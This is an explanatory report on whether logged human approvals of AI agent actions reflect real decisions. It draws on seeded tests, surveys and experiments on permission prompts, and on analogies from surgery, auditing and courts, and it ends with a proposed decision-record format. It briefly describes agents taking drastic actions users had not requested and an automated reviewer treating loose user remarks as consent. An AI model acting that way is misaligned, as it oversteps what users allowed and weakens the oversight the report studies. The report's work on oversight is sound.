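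The fourth is the worst case for an investigator because the status field is filled in, but with the opposite of what the person decided. Nothing looks missing, and only the original answer would reveal the error. Deng and colleagues chose public workflows whose approval paths were easy to interpret, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate of how often this happens inside companies.

They also found the reverse failure. After a pause, the agent framework CrewAI did not carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although it had stored the approvals. In Google's framework, when a person's approvals of two cancellations arrived together, only one cancellation happened. This occurred in all three test tasks with each of three models. An approval in a log therefore doesn't prove that the action took place.

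Another of their tests resembles the conditional approvals at Bashi. In a banking simulation, the approval of a transfer applied only if a certain reserve would remain in the account. Another payment went through first, so the condition no longer held. The software made the transfer anyway in all four runs with each of the three models. A log of those runs could accurately show a request, an approval and a completed transfer. To find the error, an investigator would need to know the condition and check the balance when the transfer was made.

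## Does a recorded approval show that someone decided?

Even when a log correctly shows that a person, not an agent using their account, approved a request, the person may have read it and judged it acceptable, or may have clicked the button to get back to work. A *seeded test* can help tell these apart by placing a known bad request among real ones and measuring whether reviewers catch it.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

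Anthropic reported such a test in the article that announced Claude Code's new default mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

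Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command and the other 910 approved it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and habit, though the obvious explanation, may not account for all of the difference. Unless the organisers chose at random when the command appeared, the second group may include more people who click through prompts quickly, because they reach 50 prompts sooner.

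The setting probably lowered the overall figure too. The testers had no production database to lose, and someone who knows the code belongs to a study may read a destructive command, decide it can't do real harm, and let it run. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, an automated reviewer that blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), so the company had an interest in people doing badly. These are good reasons not to assume that engineers at work would catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even so, 910 people gave an approval that would look the same in a log as a considered one.

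In ordinary use, whether an approval reflects a decision seems to depend partly on the kind of request. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits. A plan describes a whole piece of work in plain language, and users evidently read many of them. The gap doesn't reflect attention alone, though, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

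### How much an approval is worth

These rates allow a rough calculation of what an auditor learns from an approval. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous, that users approve 97% of the safe ones, and that they approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Out of 100,000 requests:

- 1,000 are dangerous, and users approve 864 of them.
- 99,000 are safe, and users approve 96,030 of them.

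Dangerous requests then make up 864 of the 96,894 approved ones, or about 0.89%. The auditor would have put the chance of danger at 1% before looking at the log, so seeing an approval barely changes that estimate. On the same figures, seeing a rejection raises it to about 4.4%.

The 86.4% approval rate comes from the experiment, while 97% is the share of all prompts that users approve in ordinary use. Applying the 97% to safe requests is an assumption, but it hardly affects the answer. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, which would give 0.93%. If users approved every safe request, the answer would be 0.87%. The weak point in the calculation is the 86.4%, for the reasons already given.

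Two other experiments measured both rates in the same people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it has filled with raw invoice rows. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing looks wrong in an ordinary prompt with a short description. A more elaborate prompt quoted the user's instruction and stated what the action would amount to, given the earlier steps.

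*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who approved the requests | Approval rate for acceptable requests | Approval rate for bad requests | Chance that an approved request is bad, if 1% of all requests are |
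|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 97% (assumed) | 86.4% | 0.89% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 0.60% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 0.43% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequences | 85.8% | 24.2% | 0.28% |

Approvals were stronger evidence of a decision in these two experiments than in Anthropic's, but bad requests were far more common. Half of the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other were bad, so participants had reason to stay alert. People at work may see thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one.

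The rows from Hossain and colleagues also show that the value of an approval depends on what the reviewer could see. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts in any form. Volunteers who got them as a plain list of events, without a statement of the consequences, approved 32.5% of the bad requests. The study was too small to establish that the statement did better than the list. If a prompt leaves out the relevant facts, an approval cannot record a decision about them, however carefully the person read the prompt.

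Yan's "bad" requests are a milder category. Of the 34 people who ruled on every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many of those who approved the call probably wanted it. The difference between the two rates is good evidence of judgement, since people clicking without reading would have approved both actions about equally often.

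### When most requests really are safe

A high approval rate may only mean that most requests deserve approval. Anthropic accepts that most of its approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would allow nearly all of those.

In the worked example, users approve 96.9% of all requests and catch about one dangerous command in seven. If they caught every dangerous command and treated the safe ones as before, they would approve 96.0%. An auditor who saw only the overall rate could not tell the two cases apart, so a figure like 97% doesn't justify inferring carelessness, although Anthropic partly does so.

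The objection does not apply to the seeded test, because its organisers knew that the command was dangerous, but the test lacked a realistic setting. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions that relied on manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because an AI model graded the harm, users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task, and some of the harmful actions may have run under standing permissions without a new approval.

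A better version of the objection is that approving without reading can be sensible. A developer who runs an agent in an isolated copy of a project, with backups, loses little if a command goes wrong. That developer may have thought hard about the arrangement and then clicked through a hundred prompts without reading any. The trust decision was the choice to use the isolated copy, and the approvals involved no further decision. An investigator who studied only the approvals would wrongly conclude that nobody had considered the risk.

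### What developers report about their own approvals

Surveys suggest that approving without close reading is common even among careful people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

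A company cannot point to thorough code review as evidence that its developers consider what their agents do. A reviewer can reread code after the agent has written it, but a developer answering an approval prompt has to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet. That effect may never appear in the code, since a command that deletes a database, for example, leaves no trace in the program the agent was writing.

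The developers were somewhat more careful with some actions than with others. About 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or connected services. But developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were not more careful. Of these, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many requests they approved. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so the approval may often be the only record of human involvement.

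*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

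Both surveys rely on self-reports, and few people like to admit to carelessness, so the true figures are probably worse. Wu and colleagues also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or carries little risk. In the other survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An approval of a deletion is therefore better evidence of a decision than an approval of a file read, even when the same person gave both.

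Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past approvals should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the same answer in future, because the clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Doing so would turn a habit into a standing permission that nobody chose. Anthropic's automated reviewer has had a related problem. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it let 17% through. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer treated something the user had said as consent to a more drastic action. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the reviewer found "approval-shaped evidence" but failed to check what the approval covered, and an auditor who accepts a signature as proof of a decision makes the same mistake.

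People who ask to be consulted do not necessarily consider their answers carefully either. Another group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They were later asked about 199 overreaching actions and approved 133 (67%), compared with 40% in the group that ruled on everything. The comparison is imperfect because people who set rules saw only the actions that their own rules sent back. Still, it shows that "ask" in a settings file records a wish to decide later, and that the later decision can be lenient.

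### Surgical checklists and the people watching

In surgery, we can compare the record of a safety check with what happened in the operating room. Many hospitals use a version of the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation before the first incision, then checks a final set of items before the patient leaves the room. Afterwards, somebody records that the team completed the checklist.

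In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) found that staff at a children's hospital followed many of the checklist's items poorly. In most cases they checked only four of the 13, according to a summary on the blog Spread Good Practice (2012). The researchers blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist, which suggests that many staff did not know what a completed item required of them. Such staff can tick a box honestly without having done what a reader of the form would assume.

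*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review of 26 studies, found the same kind of gap. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases, but the share that observers saw them complete varied greatly between studies. Completion was lowest in the last phase, at below 50%.

Hospitals' own reports are very different. After Ontario made the checklist mandatory, its hospitals reported compliance of 92% to 100%, according to Healthy Debate (2015), a Canadian health policy magazine. A study led by the surgeon David Urbach found no significant effect on complications or deaths. That alone doesn't show that staff were skipping items, and Urbach thought the province's operating rooms might already have been too good for a large improvement. The observers and the Ontario hospitals also covered different operations, so the difference between their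 figures isn't meaningful. But hospitals can easily report a rate close to 100% when one tick stands for a dozen separate acts, and the observational studies show how much staff can leave out and still tick the box.

### Auditors who check reviewers, and a court that did not believe one

Financial audits include an *engagement quality review*, in which a reviewer examines the audit team's work and must concur before the firm issues its report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, treats the approval and the review as separate. Its *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) lists a missing approval as one failure and poor documentation of the review as another. A firm can also fail if it appoints a reviewer without the necessary competence or if the reviewer misses deficiencies in the audit.

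In that last case the file may be in order, and inspectors discover the problem by rechecking the audit and finding errors that the reviewer should have caught. These errors test the reviewer much as deliberately planted ones would, although a reviewer can miss an error after a serious effort. O'Bannon (2023), in *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews*, reports that inspectors criticized these reviews at 42% of the firms inspected in 2022, up from 37% in 2020. The figure covers every kind of failure on the list, so it does not show how many reviewers approved without looking.

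In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human approvals at Uber were real. Software had flagged several drivers for possible fraud, and Uber had closed their accounts. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. Uber answered that people had made these decisions. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the case, reports that two employees on Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed a driver's account.

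The appeal court did not accept this safeguard, though the lower court had. On paper it is strong, much like a rule that two engineers must approve every change to a program. WageIndicator's *April 2023* gives the appeal court's reasoning. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The company gave no examples or numbers of cases in which staff had contacted a driver after the first warning and based the final decision on that conversation. It had therefore not shown that the human review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". As a result, the decisions counted as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers.

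The court found only that Uber had failed to prove that its employees thought before they clicked. The Kraków team may have studied every file with care, but a company that wants credit for human judgement will need evidence beyond the approval itself. The court indicated that it would have helped to show cases in which the employees had learned something that was not available to the software and could have decided differently.

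### Testing the reviewer

A record of disagreement was the evidence most likely to have persuaded the court. Approvals are stronger evidence that someone decided if reviewers sometimes overrule the software. But the disagreement rate alone can mislead. It may be low because the software is usually right, and a company could raise it by telling its staff to refuse every tenth case. The rate is informative when refusals depend on the content of the request, as they did when Yan's participants allowed the airport call and refused the public post. Hossain and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. The prompt that stated the consequences cut approvals of bad requests by 31 percentage points and approvals of acceptable ones by six, so people were mostly telling the two apart and not just becoming more suspicious.

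Review time is easier to collect, since most systems already log when a request appeared and when someone answered it. It works best as evidence against a decision, because nobody can read a 5,000-word risk assessment in 20 seconds. A long interval proves very little, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. A short interval doesn't always mean that nobody decided. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, and their answers still varied sensibly with what the assistant wanted to do. With the ordinary prompt in the other experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds, and people approved more than half of the bad requests. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how much there was to read.

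Seeded tests, which plant bad requests for reviewers to catch, give the most direct evidence, and an organisation can run them on its own reviewers. A modest number of planted requests is enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything. Someone who catches a quarter of bad requests would miss ten in a row only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so missing all ten suggests an even lower catch rate. Approving a planted request must be harmless, which Anthropic's study ensured by changing only the text that testers saw.

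Which items a company plants matters more than how many. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers given a full list of events approved 10 of 40 bad requests whose fault was visible in the request itself, and 29 of 80 whose fault appeared only in combination with earlier steps. A company that planted only blatant errors would overestimate its reviewers. Reviewers who know that tests are coming may also pay more attention, which is welcome but makes their results a poor guide to approvals from before the tests began. Even a good score doesn't show that a reviewer examined a particular request. Someone who catches 80% of planted items may still have clicked through the request that later caused an accident.

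For a single approval, an investigator can question the person who gave it. Asking what the person understood works better than asking about their attitude. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly after the ordinary prompt and 82% after a prompt that stated the consequences, so their answers reflected how much they had understood. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under every arrangement, including the one that let the most overreaching actions through.

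The questions also have to come before anyone knows the outcome and before the approver rereads the file. A colleague could ask on the same day what the request would have changed and what the alternative was. The adviser who signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports could not have said which hazards were still open.

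## Does requiring an explicit decision produce one?

Seeded tests measure how well people judge the requests that reach them, but many defaults go unexamined because nobody was asked to decide. The obvious remedy is to require someone to decide by a deadline, and a change in one company's pension paperwork shows that this can work.

### A pension form with a deadline

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial services company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), a workplace pension plan. Until November 1997, new full-time staff had to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join. After that, the company gave them a telephone number to call if they wanted to join, and those who did nothing were not enrolled. The company made the change for administrative convenience and did not expect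 it to affect enrolment.

The researchers compared 2,231 people hired between January and July 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. Three months after starting work, 69% of the first group had joined, against 41% of the second. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and to five after three and a half. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%, so the form mostly brought forward decisions people would otherwise have put off.

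Requiring a decision doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly. Soon after joining the company, the first group chose contribution rates much like those the second group had reached after 30 months. Haphazard choices should also have produced more unexplained variation in the first group's rates, but the researchers found less after adjusting for pay, age and similar factors. They concede that less variation could also mean that people took less account of their own circumstances.

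This was not a randomised experiment, and the company moved from paper to telephone at the same time, so the researchers could not separate the effect of that move from the effect of requiring a decision. The company also improved the plan, for example by allowing loans, but that should have raised enrolment in the second group and narrowed the gap.

The form also helped anyone reading the company's files, because it recorded employees' decisions. The company's human resources staff said that about 5% of employees never returned it, and the company treated them as having declined. At three months, 31% of the employees in the study were outside the plan. If the 5% figure holds for the whole study group, roughly 26% of the group had refused in writing. Under the telephone system, 59% were outside the plan at three months, and nobody could tell who had decided against a pension and who had never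 thought about it.

Almost everyone complied, although there was no formal penalty. Carroll and colleagues think this was because the form came in a packet with other forms that the law required, and because staff followed up with people who didn't return it.

Overseeing AI is harder than filling in the pension form. The employee made one choice, about their own money, and could say yes or no equally easily. Someone who supervises an agent answers similar questions all day, often about risks to other people, and usually has to say yes for the work to continue. The pension study can't show how carefully people would have completed a fiftieth form, but the testers who had already answered 50 permission prompts caught very few dangerous commands. The pension form is more like the single entry that an organisation makes when it starts using a system.

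Carroll and colleagues also worked out that a forced choice is better than a default for people who tend to procrastinate and whose best options differ widely, while a default is better for people who know less about their own best option than whoever sets it. The researchers would therefore make employees choose how much to save, but give them a clear default for how to invest it. By the same reasoning, a hospital should have to decide whether to rely on a diagnostic tool, because hospitals differ and can easily put the question off. A default is better for the tool's 40 technical settings, because nurses asked to choose them would probably guess.

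### What mock jurors did with a risk analysis

Unlike an employee's signed pension form, a company's written decision to accept a risk can be used against the signer. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how much this matters in an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service (*Corporate Risk Analysis*, 2000). Each read about a carmaker that had not adopted a safer electrical design, which would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. Courts had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and how much to award.

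Viscusi later ran a sequel with 206 people. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarises both.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | No change | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the US road safety regulator did | No reduction | $10 million |
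| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company said it never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: analysis presented alongside safety improvements that similar studies had led to | 76% | $1 million |

The third company's analysis followed the government's method, under which a change costing $4 million per life was not worth making. The company received the largest penalty, perhaps because participants treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. Both of Viscusi's accounts report that awards were larger when a company had done an analysis. The working paper's abstract also reports that analysis made punitive damages more likely, while the published abstract reports only that sound analysis did not make them less likely.

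However, participants read that the company without an analysis "thought there might be some risk" and that the company did not expect it to be significant. Viscusi therefore compared a casual judgement with a calculated one, and did not test how jurors treat a company that never considered the risk. The results suggest that putting a price on lives angers people, which is a narrower finding than that people punish anyone who makes an explicit decision.

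The last row of the table is more encouraging. The median award was the same as with no analysis when participants learned that similar studies had led to improvements in other parts of the car, and that the company had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. The follow-up study had only about 100 people per scenario, so the difference between 76% and 85% may be due to chance. But a record of what the company did instead seems to have removed most of the penalty for doing the analysis.

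Real verdicts are harder to interpret. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' evidence included a 1973 memo that valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. They argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that at a more realistic $7 million per life, the benefit was $77 per car. GM should have moved the tank, so the jurors had good reason to object to the decision as well as the memo.

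Other scholars have questioned how surprising or general the experimental result is. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that it should surprise nobody after the public outcry over Ford's use of a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to the Pinto. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputed an earlier article that Viscusi co-wrote on how badly juries manage risk. The participants in the experiment also answered a survey alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages. This difference matters for AI records because regulators and judges, rather than juries, will probably read many of them.

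### The advantages of not knowing

Viscusi argues that the earlier verdicts taught GM to stop analysing risks openly. In 2014, the company recalled cars with faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths. It had told officials to avoid the word "defect". Staff also described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it. Minutes of such a meeting would have shown a decision. The 315-page report of the investigation that GM commissioned mentions no safety study of the switch. Viscusi infers the verdicts' effect from the order of events, and companies also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

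The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls the general pattern *strategic ignorance*. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues that ignorance can help institutions obtain resources and deny liability after a crisis. Her main case is the US licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She suggests that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to claim that they knew the least about a drug's safety.

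*Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013) provides laboratory evidence for the incentive she describes. One player chose how to divide money and could decline to find out how the choice would affect a second player. A third player could then punish the first. Third players punished an unfair outcome less when the first player had stayed ignorant than when the first player had looked and chosen the same outcome. Viscusi's scenarios lack this comparison, although the players in this study were dividing small sums in a game and had no duty to investigate.

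A manager who avoids a question because the answer may be awkward has chosen not to find out, unlike one who never thought of the question. That choice is not a trust decision, and in the files both cases look like unexamined defaults. Courts can partly address such avoidance with the "ostrich instruction", which McGoey explained in an interview with New Humanist. Under this principle, deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal acts is no defence. It helped to convict executives at the energy company Enron, but McGoey considers that case fairly isolated. It would also do little about most AI use, which is legal.

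McGoey admits that nobody knows how often strategic ignorance works, because the most successful examples never come to light. Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, declines to treat an organisation as having a single strategic intent set by its leaders. That seems right for cases like the Dallas hospital's unencrypted laptops, where several departments may each have expected another to raise the matter.

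A rule requiring written decisions makes it harder to claim ignorance, but gives people more documents to hide things in. *Inert facts and the illusion of knowledge* (2012), a study based on observation in HIV clinics, describes staff burying awkward information under regulatory paperwork, which they used to give an impression of knowledge and deflect further questions. Staff also used the division of labour as a pretext for keeping key facts apart.

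### When attention moves to the form

Paperwork can also hide a risk when nobody intends it to. Safety researchers use the term *safety clutter* for work done in the name of safety that does not make operations safer. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied it in North American construction. They held three day-long discussions with 29 safety experts, then spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites.

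One work permit needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight. An online hazard analysis took 45 minutes, and many of its steps did not apply to the job. A worker described spending more than an hour and a half each morning on four safety forms. Someone who received a dozen near-miss reports a week said there were too many to read, and suspected that managers only wanted the numbers.

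An auditor reading the record might take the four signatures as evidence that four people considered the risk, when three of the signers had no relevant oversight. Each signer may also have assumed that another had checked. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how safety activities can reassure people without good reason, as the Nimrod safety case did.

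Organisations find it easier to add such requirements than to remove them. Workers told Raheemy and colleagues that accidents led to new procedures and repeated training, but nobody asked why the existing ones had failed. An organisation under pressure from accumulating requirements may comply in bulk, as the Office of Personnel Management did when it extended all its expiring authorisations in one memorandum.

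The objection has limits, because Raheemy and colleagues recorded what experienced people considered useless and did not measure whether the forms prevented injuries. A worker who fills in a fall-protection sheet every morning and never falls cannot know whether the sheet helped. The researchers acknowledge that no one has established a direct causal link between clutter and serious accidents. They also stress that clutter usually lies in how people carry out an activity, so the same briefing can be useful on one site and wasteful on another. Their findings justify questioning each field and signature on a decision form, but not abolishing the form.

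### Legal protection for candid records

To counter the incentive against writing things down, Viscusi proposes a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions. A company that analysed a risk using the government's method and value for a life could present the analysis in its defence, but an injured person could not introduce it as evidence. The company would lose this protection if it rejected a safety measure that the analysis favoured. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval.

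He does not report a trial of this proposal. It would mostly harm injured people, who would lose evidence of what the company knew. It would also be hard to apply to AI. A court can check whether a carmaker used the official value of a life, which was $9.1 million in 2015, but there is no comparable standard method for deciding whether to rely on an AI system. Without one, companies could protect almost any document by calling it a risk analysis.

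Narrower protections exist. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to outside safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses. The law does not cover patients' original medical records, so injured patients keep some of their evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's later analysis of an incident while leaving the original decision record open to investigators. But the rule would not protect that record, so managers could still be afraid to write candidly when they make the decision.

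### Fewer decisions, and defaults for the rest

Asking for fewer decisions would leave people more time for each. Some evidence for this comes from coding, where users of Claude Code reject far more whole plans than single commands. The US government has tried a version of this approach by requiring written risk acceptance only for high-impact AI, and the EU plans to do the same for high-risk systems. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* project set out to run field experiments on removing redundant safety work. Until such experiments have results, the claim that people use the freed time to control serious risks is plausible but untested.

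The downside falls on whoever is exposed to the risks below the threshold. Applying the threshold also requires knowing the stakes in advance. The PocketOS token was meant for managing web domains, which would have fallen below any sensible threshold. A rule based on what the token could do, rather than on its purpose, would have caught it.

For decisions below the threshold, someone with authority can review a default once and adopt it for everyone, as some pension plans have done with automatic enrollment. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which enrolling new employees automatically raised participation by more than 50 percentage points, and about three-quarters of participants at first kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. In 2007, 26% of eligible American employees worked for companies that enrolled people automatically.

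The same research shows that employees also stay with bad defaults, even when leaving them would easily gain them money. People in atypical circumstances are therefore worse off under an adopted default, often without noticing. The administrator who adopts it has to study it and takes the blame if it proves wrong, which is another reason to accept a vendor's setting without comment.

### Checking a random sample

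An organisation can also require short entries for everything and examine a few of them thoroughly. Suppose it makes 1,000 decision records a year, and 5% contain only copied text. A reviewer who picks 60 at random and questions the people who signed them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one of the 1,000 records approved something disastrous, the same sample would have a 94% chance of missing it. Sampling can therefore show whether people are taking the process seriously, but it can't replace a full review of the most dangerous uses.

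The organisation pays for the reviewers, and the signers lose some time. People affected by unsampled records bear the remaining risk. Financial regulators already recheck selected audits, so the method is practical. But they still find faulty quality reviews, so inspection alone does not guarantee careful reviewing. Sampling also misses unregistered tools.

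## What should an AI oversight record contain?

An organisation has to settle what each entry should contain before it can require decisions or recheck a sample of them. The fields and templates below are a proposal based on the failures in the earlier cases, and nobody has tested them together.

### Eight fields

| Field | What the entry states | A failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | The system, its version and one stated use | Crane chose the PocketOS token for domain changes, but it could also delete data |
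| State | Approved, refused, adopted default, deferred or not considered | A blank in a register is compatible with any history |
| Decider and authority | A named person or body, and what entitles them to decide | The penalty notice for the Dallas hospital names nobody who rejected encryption |
| Alternatives | What else the decider could have chosen, including doing without the system | Staff rated the Nimrod's fatal hazard "Tolerable", and nobody can tell whether they considered changing the duct |
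| Evidence | What the decider saw, and what nobody tested | The shuttle's safety staff accepted critical risks without supporting analysis |
| Conditions | The limits within which the decision holds | GitHub stored an engineer's conditional approval at Bashi as an ordinary one |
| Expiry date | The day the decision lapses unless someone renews it | The Nimrod's record of safe flying became a worse guide as the fleet aged |
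| Reopening events | Changes that call for a new decision | The Ariane project reused software on a rocket with a different trajectory |

Each entry covers one use of a system, because an organisation can decide carefully about one use and overlook another. Software should add the date and the account that made the entry. It should also keep the old text when someone changes an entry, so that nobody can rewrite the reasons after a failure.

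Only someone with authority over a system's use may enter "approved", "refused", "adopted default" or "deferred" in the state field. A deferral also needs a date and a statement of whether staff may use the system in the meantime. Nobody can be expected to enter "not considered" unprompted, so the register's software should create an entry whenever a new tool appears in invoices or login records, set it to "not considered", and show that no person chose that state. An auditor who investigates and finds no decision can confirm the state under their own name, which is much better evidence than the automatic entry.

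Conditions and reopening events are easy to mix up. A condition limits what the system may do today, such as the largest payment it can make. A reopening event is a change that may make the old limits unsuitable, such as a move into a new country. Software can enforce many conditions, but a person usually has to decide how to respond to a reopening event.

### One refund agent, first record

Suppose an online shoe shop buys an AI agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds. In January 2027, Dana Ruiz, the head of customer service, decides to let the agent issue small refunds without human approval.

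| Deployment record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Refund agent 3.2, for refunds of up to $50 on orders delivered in the last 30 days |
| State | Approved, 11 January 2027 |
| Decider and authority | Dana Ruiz, who may accept losses of up to $20,000 a quarter under the shop's finance policy |
| Alternatives | Staff continue to make every refund, with a two-day wait; or the agent drafts refunds and staff send them |
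| Evidence | On 400 old complaints, the agent matched the staff's decision in 388. Not tested: customers who try to trick it |
| Conditions | Original card only; one refund per order; $3,000 a day in total; $50 per refund |
| Expiry date | 11 July 2027 |
| Reopening events | A new version or changed default; sales in a new country; the daily total reached three times in a month |

The same use would produce several shorter entries. Ruiz allows the agent to issue refunds above $50 only if a staff member approves each one. She refuses to let it pay refunds to a different card. The vendor's software already lets the agent refund up to $50 without approval, and she thinks this is about right, so she leaves the setting unchanged and records it as an adopted default.

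The evidence field is useful partly because it records what had not been tested. If a customer later tricks the agent into paying for shoes that arrived in perfect condition, an investigator will know that Ruiz was aware nobody had tested for this, and can ask whether a limit of $50 was a reasonable response. If the entry had listed only the 388 matches, the investigator could not tell from it whether Ruiz knew about the gap.

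### What the vendor's card should say

Ruiz knew about the untested risk because the vendor had disclosed it. An ordinary model card might have had no section on manipulation, and that omission could have meant any of several things. The proposed entry records why each gap exists and who accepted it.

| Model card entry | Refund agent 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Topic | Manipulation by customers |
| State | Considered, not tested |
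| Reason | The vendor had no realistic set of deceptive complaints |
| Who accepted the gap | Head of product safety, for this release |
| Advice to buyers | Test this before allowing refunds without approval |
| Next review | Before version 4 |

The other permitted states would be "tested and reported", "tested, result withheld", "not applicable" and "not considered". Someone outside the vendor has to set the fixed list of topics, or the card will again omit whatever nobody at the company thought of. A public card can name a role instead of a person, as long as the company keeps the person's name in its own files.

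A second entry should cover the agent's default settings. It would state the $50 limit, why the vendor chose it, and how much notice customers will get before it changes. Technically, this entry belongs in a system card, because the limit is part of the software around the model. But buyers need it wherever the vendor puts it, because they can't deliberately adopt a default they don't know about.

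### An approval the agent cannot write

The agent's log should record the source of each permission, such as a vendor's default or a single approval, and the date the setting last changed. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that auditing has to capture authorisation as a state that changes over time. An investigator who sees only today's settings can easily misread last month's log.

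In the example, the agent's requests pass through the shop's payment gateway, a program that checks each refund and sends it to the payment provider. The gateway writes the log, which the agent cannot access. Here are the log entries for two refunds of the same amount, one before a vendor update on 3 May and one after.

| Agent log entry | 19 April | 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund of $82.00 for order 55107, to the original card | Refund of $82.00 for order 56290, to the original card |
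| Agent | Version 3.2, using its own account | Version 3.3, using its own account |
| Source of permission | Single approval | Vendor's default limit of $100, changed on 3 May |
| Deployment record | Refunds above $50, which need approval | Refunds above $50, which need approval |
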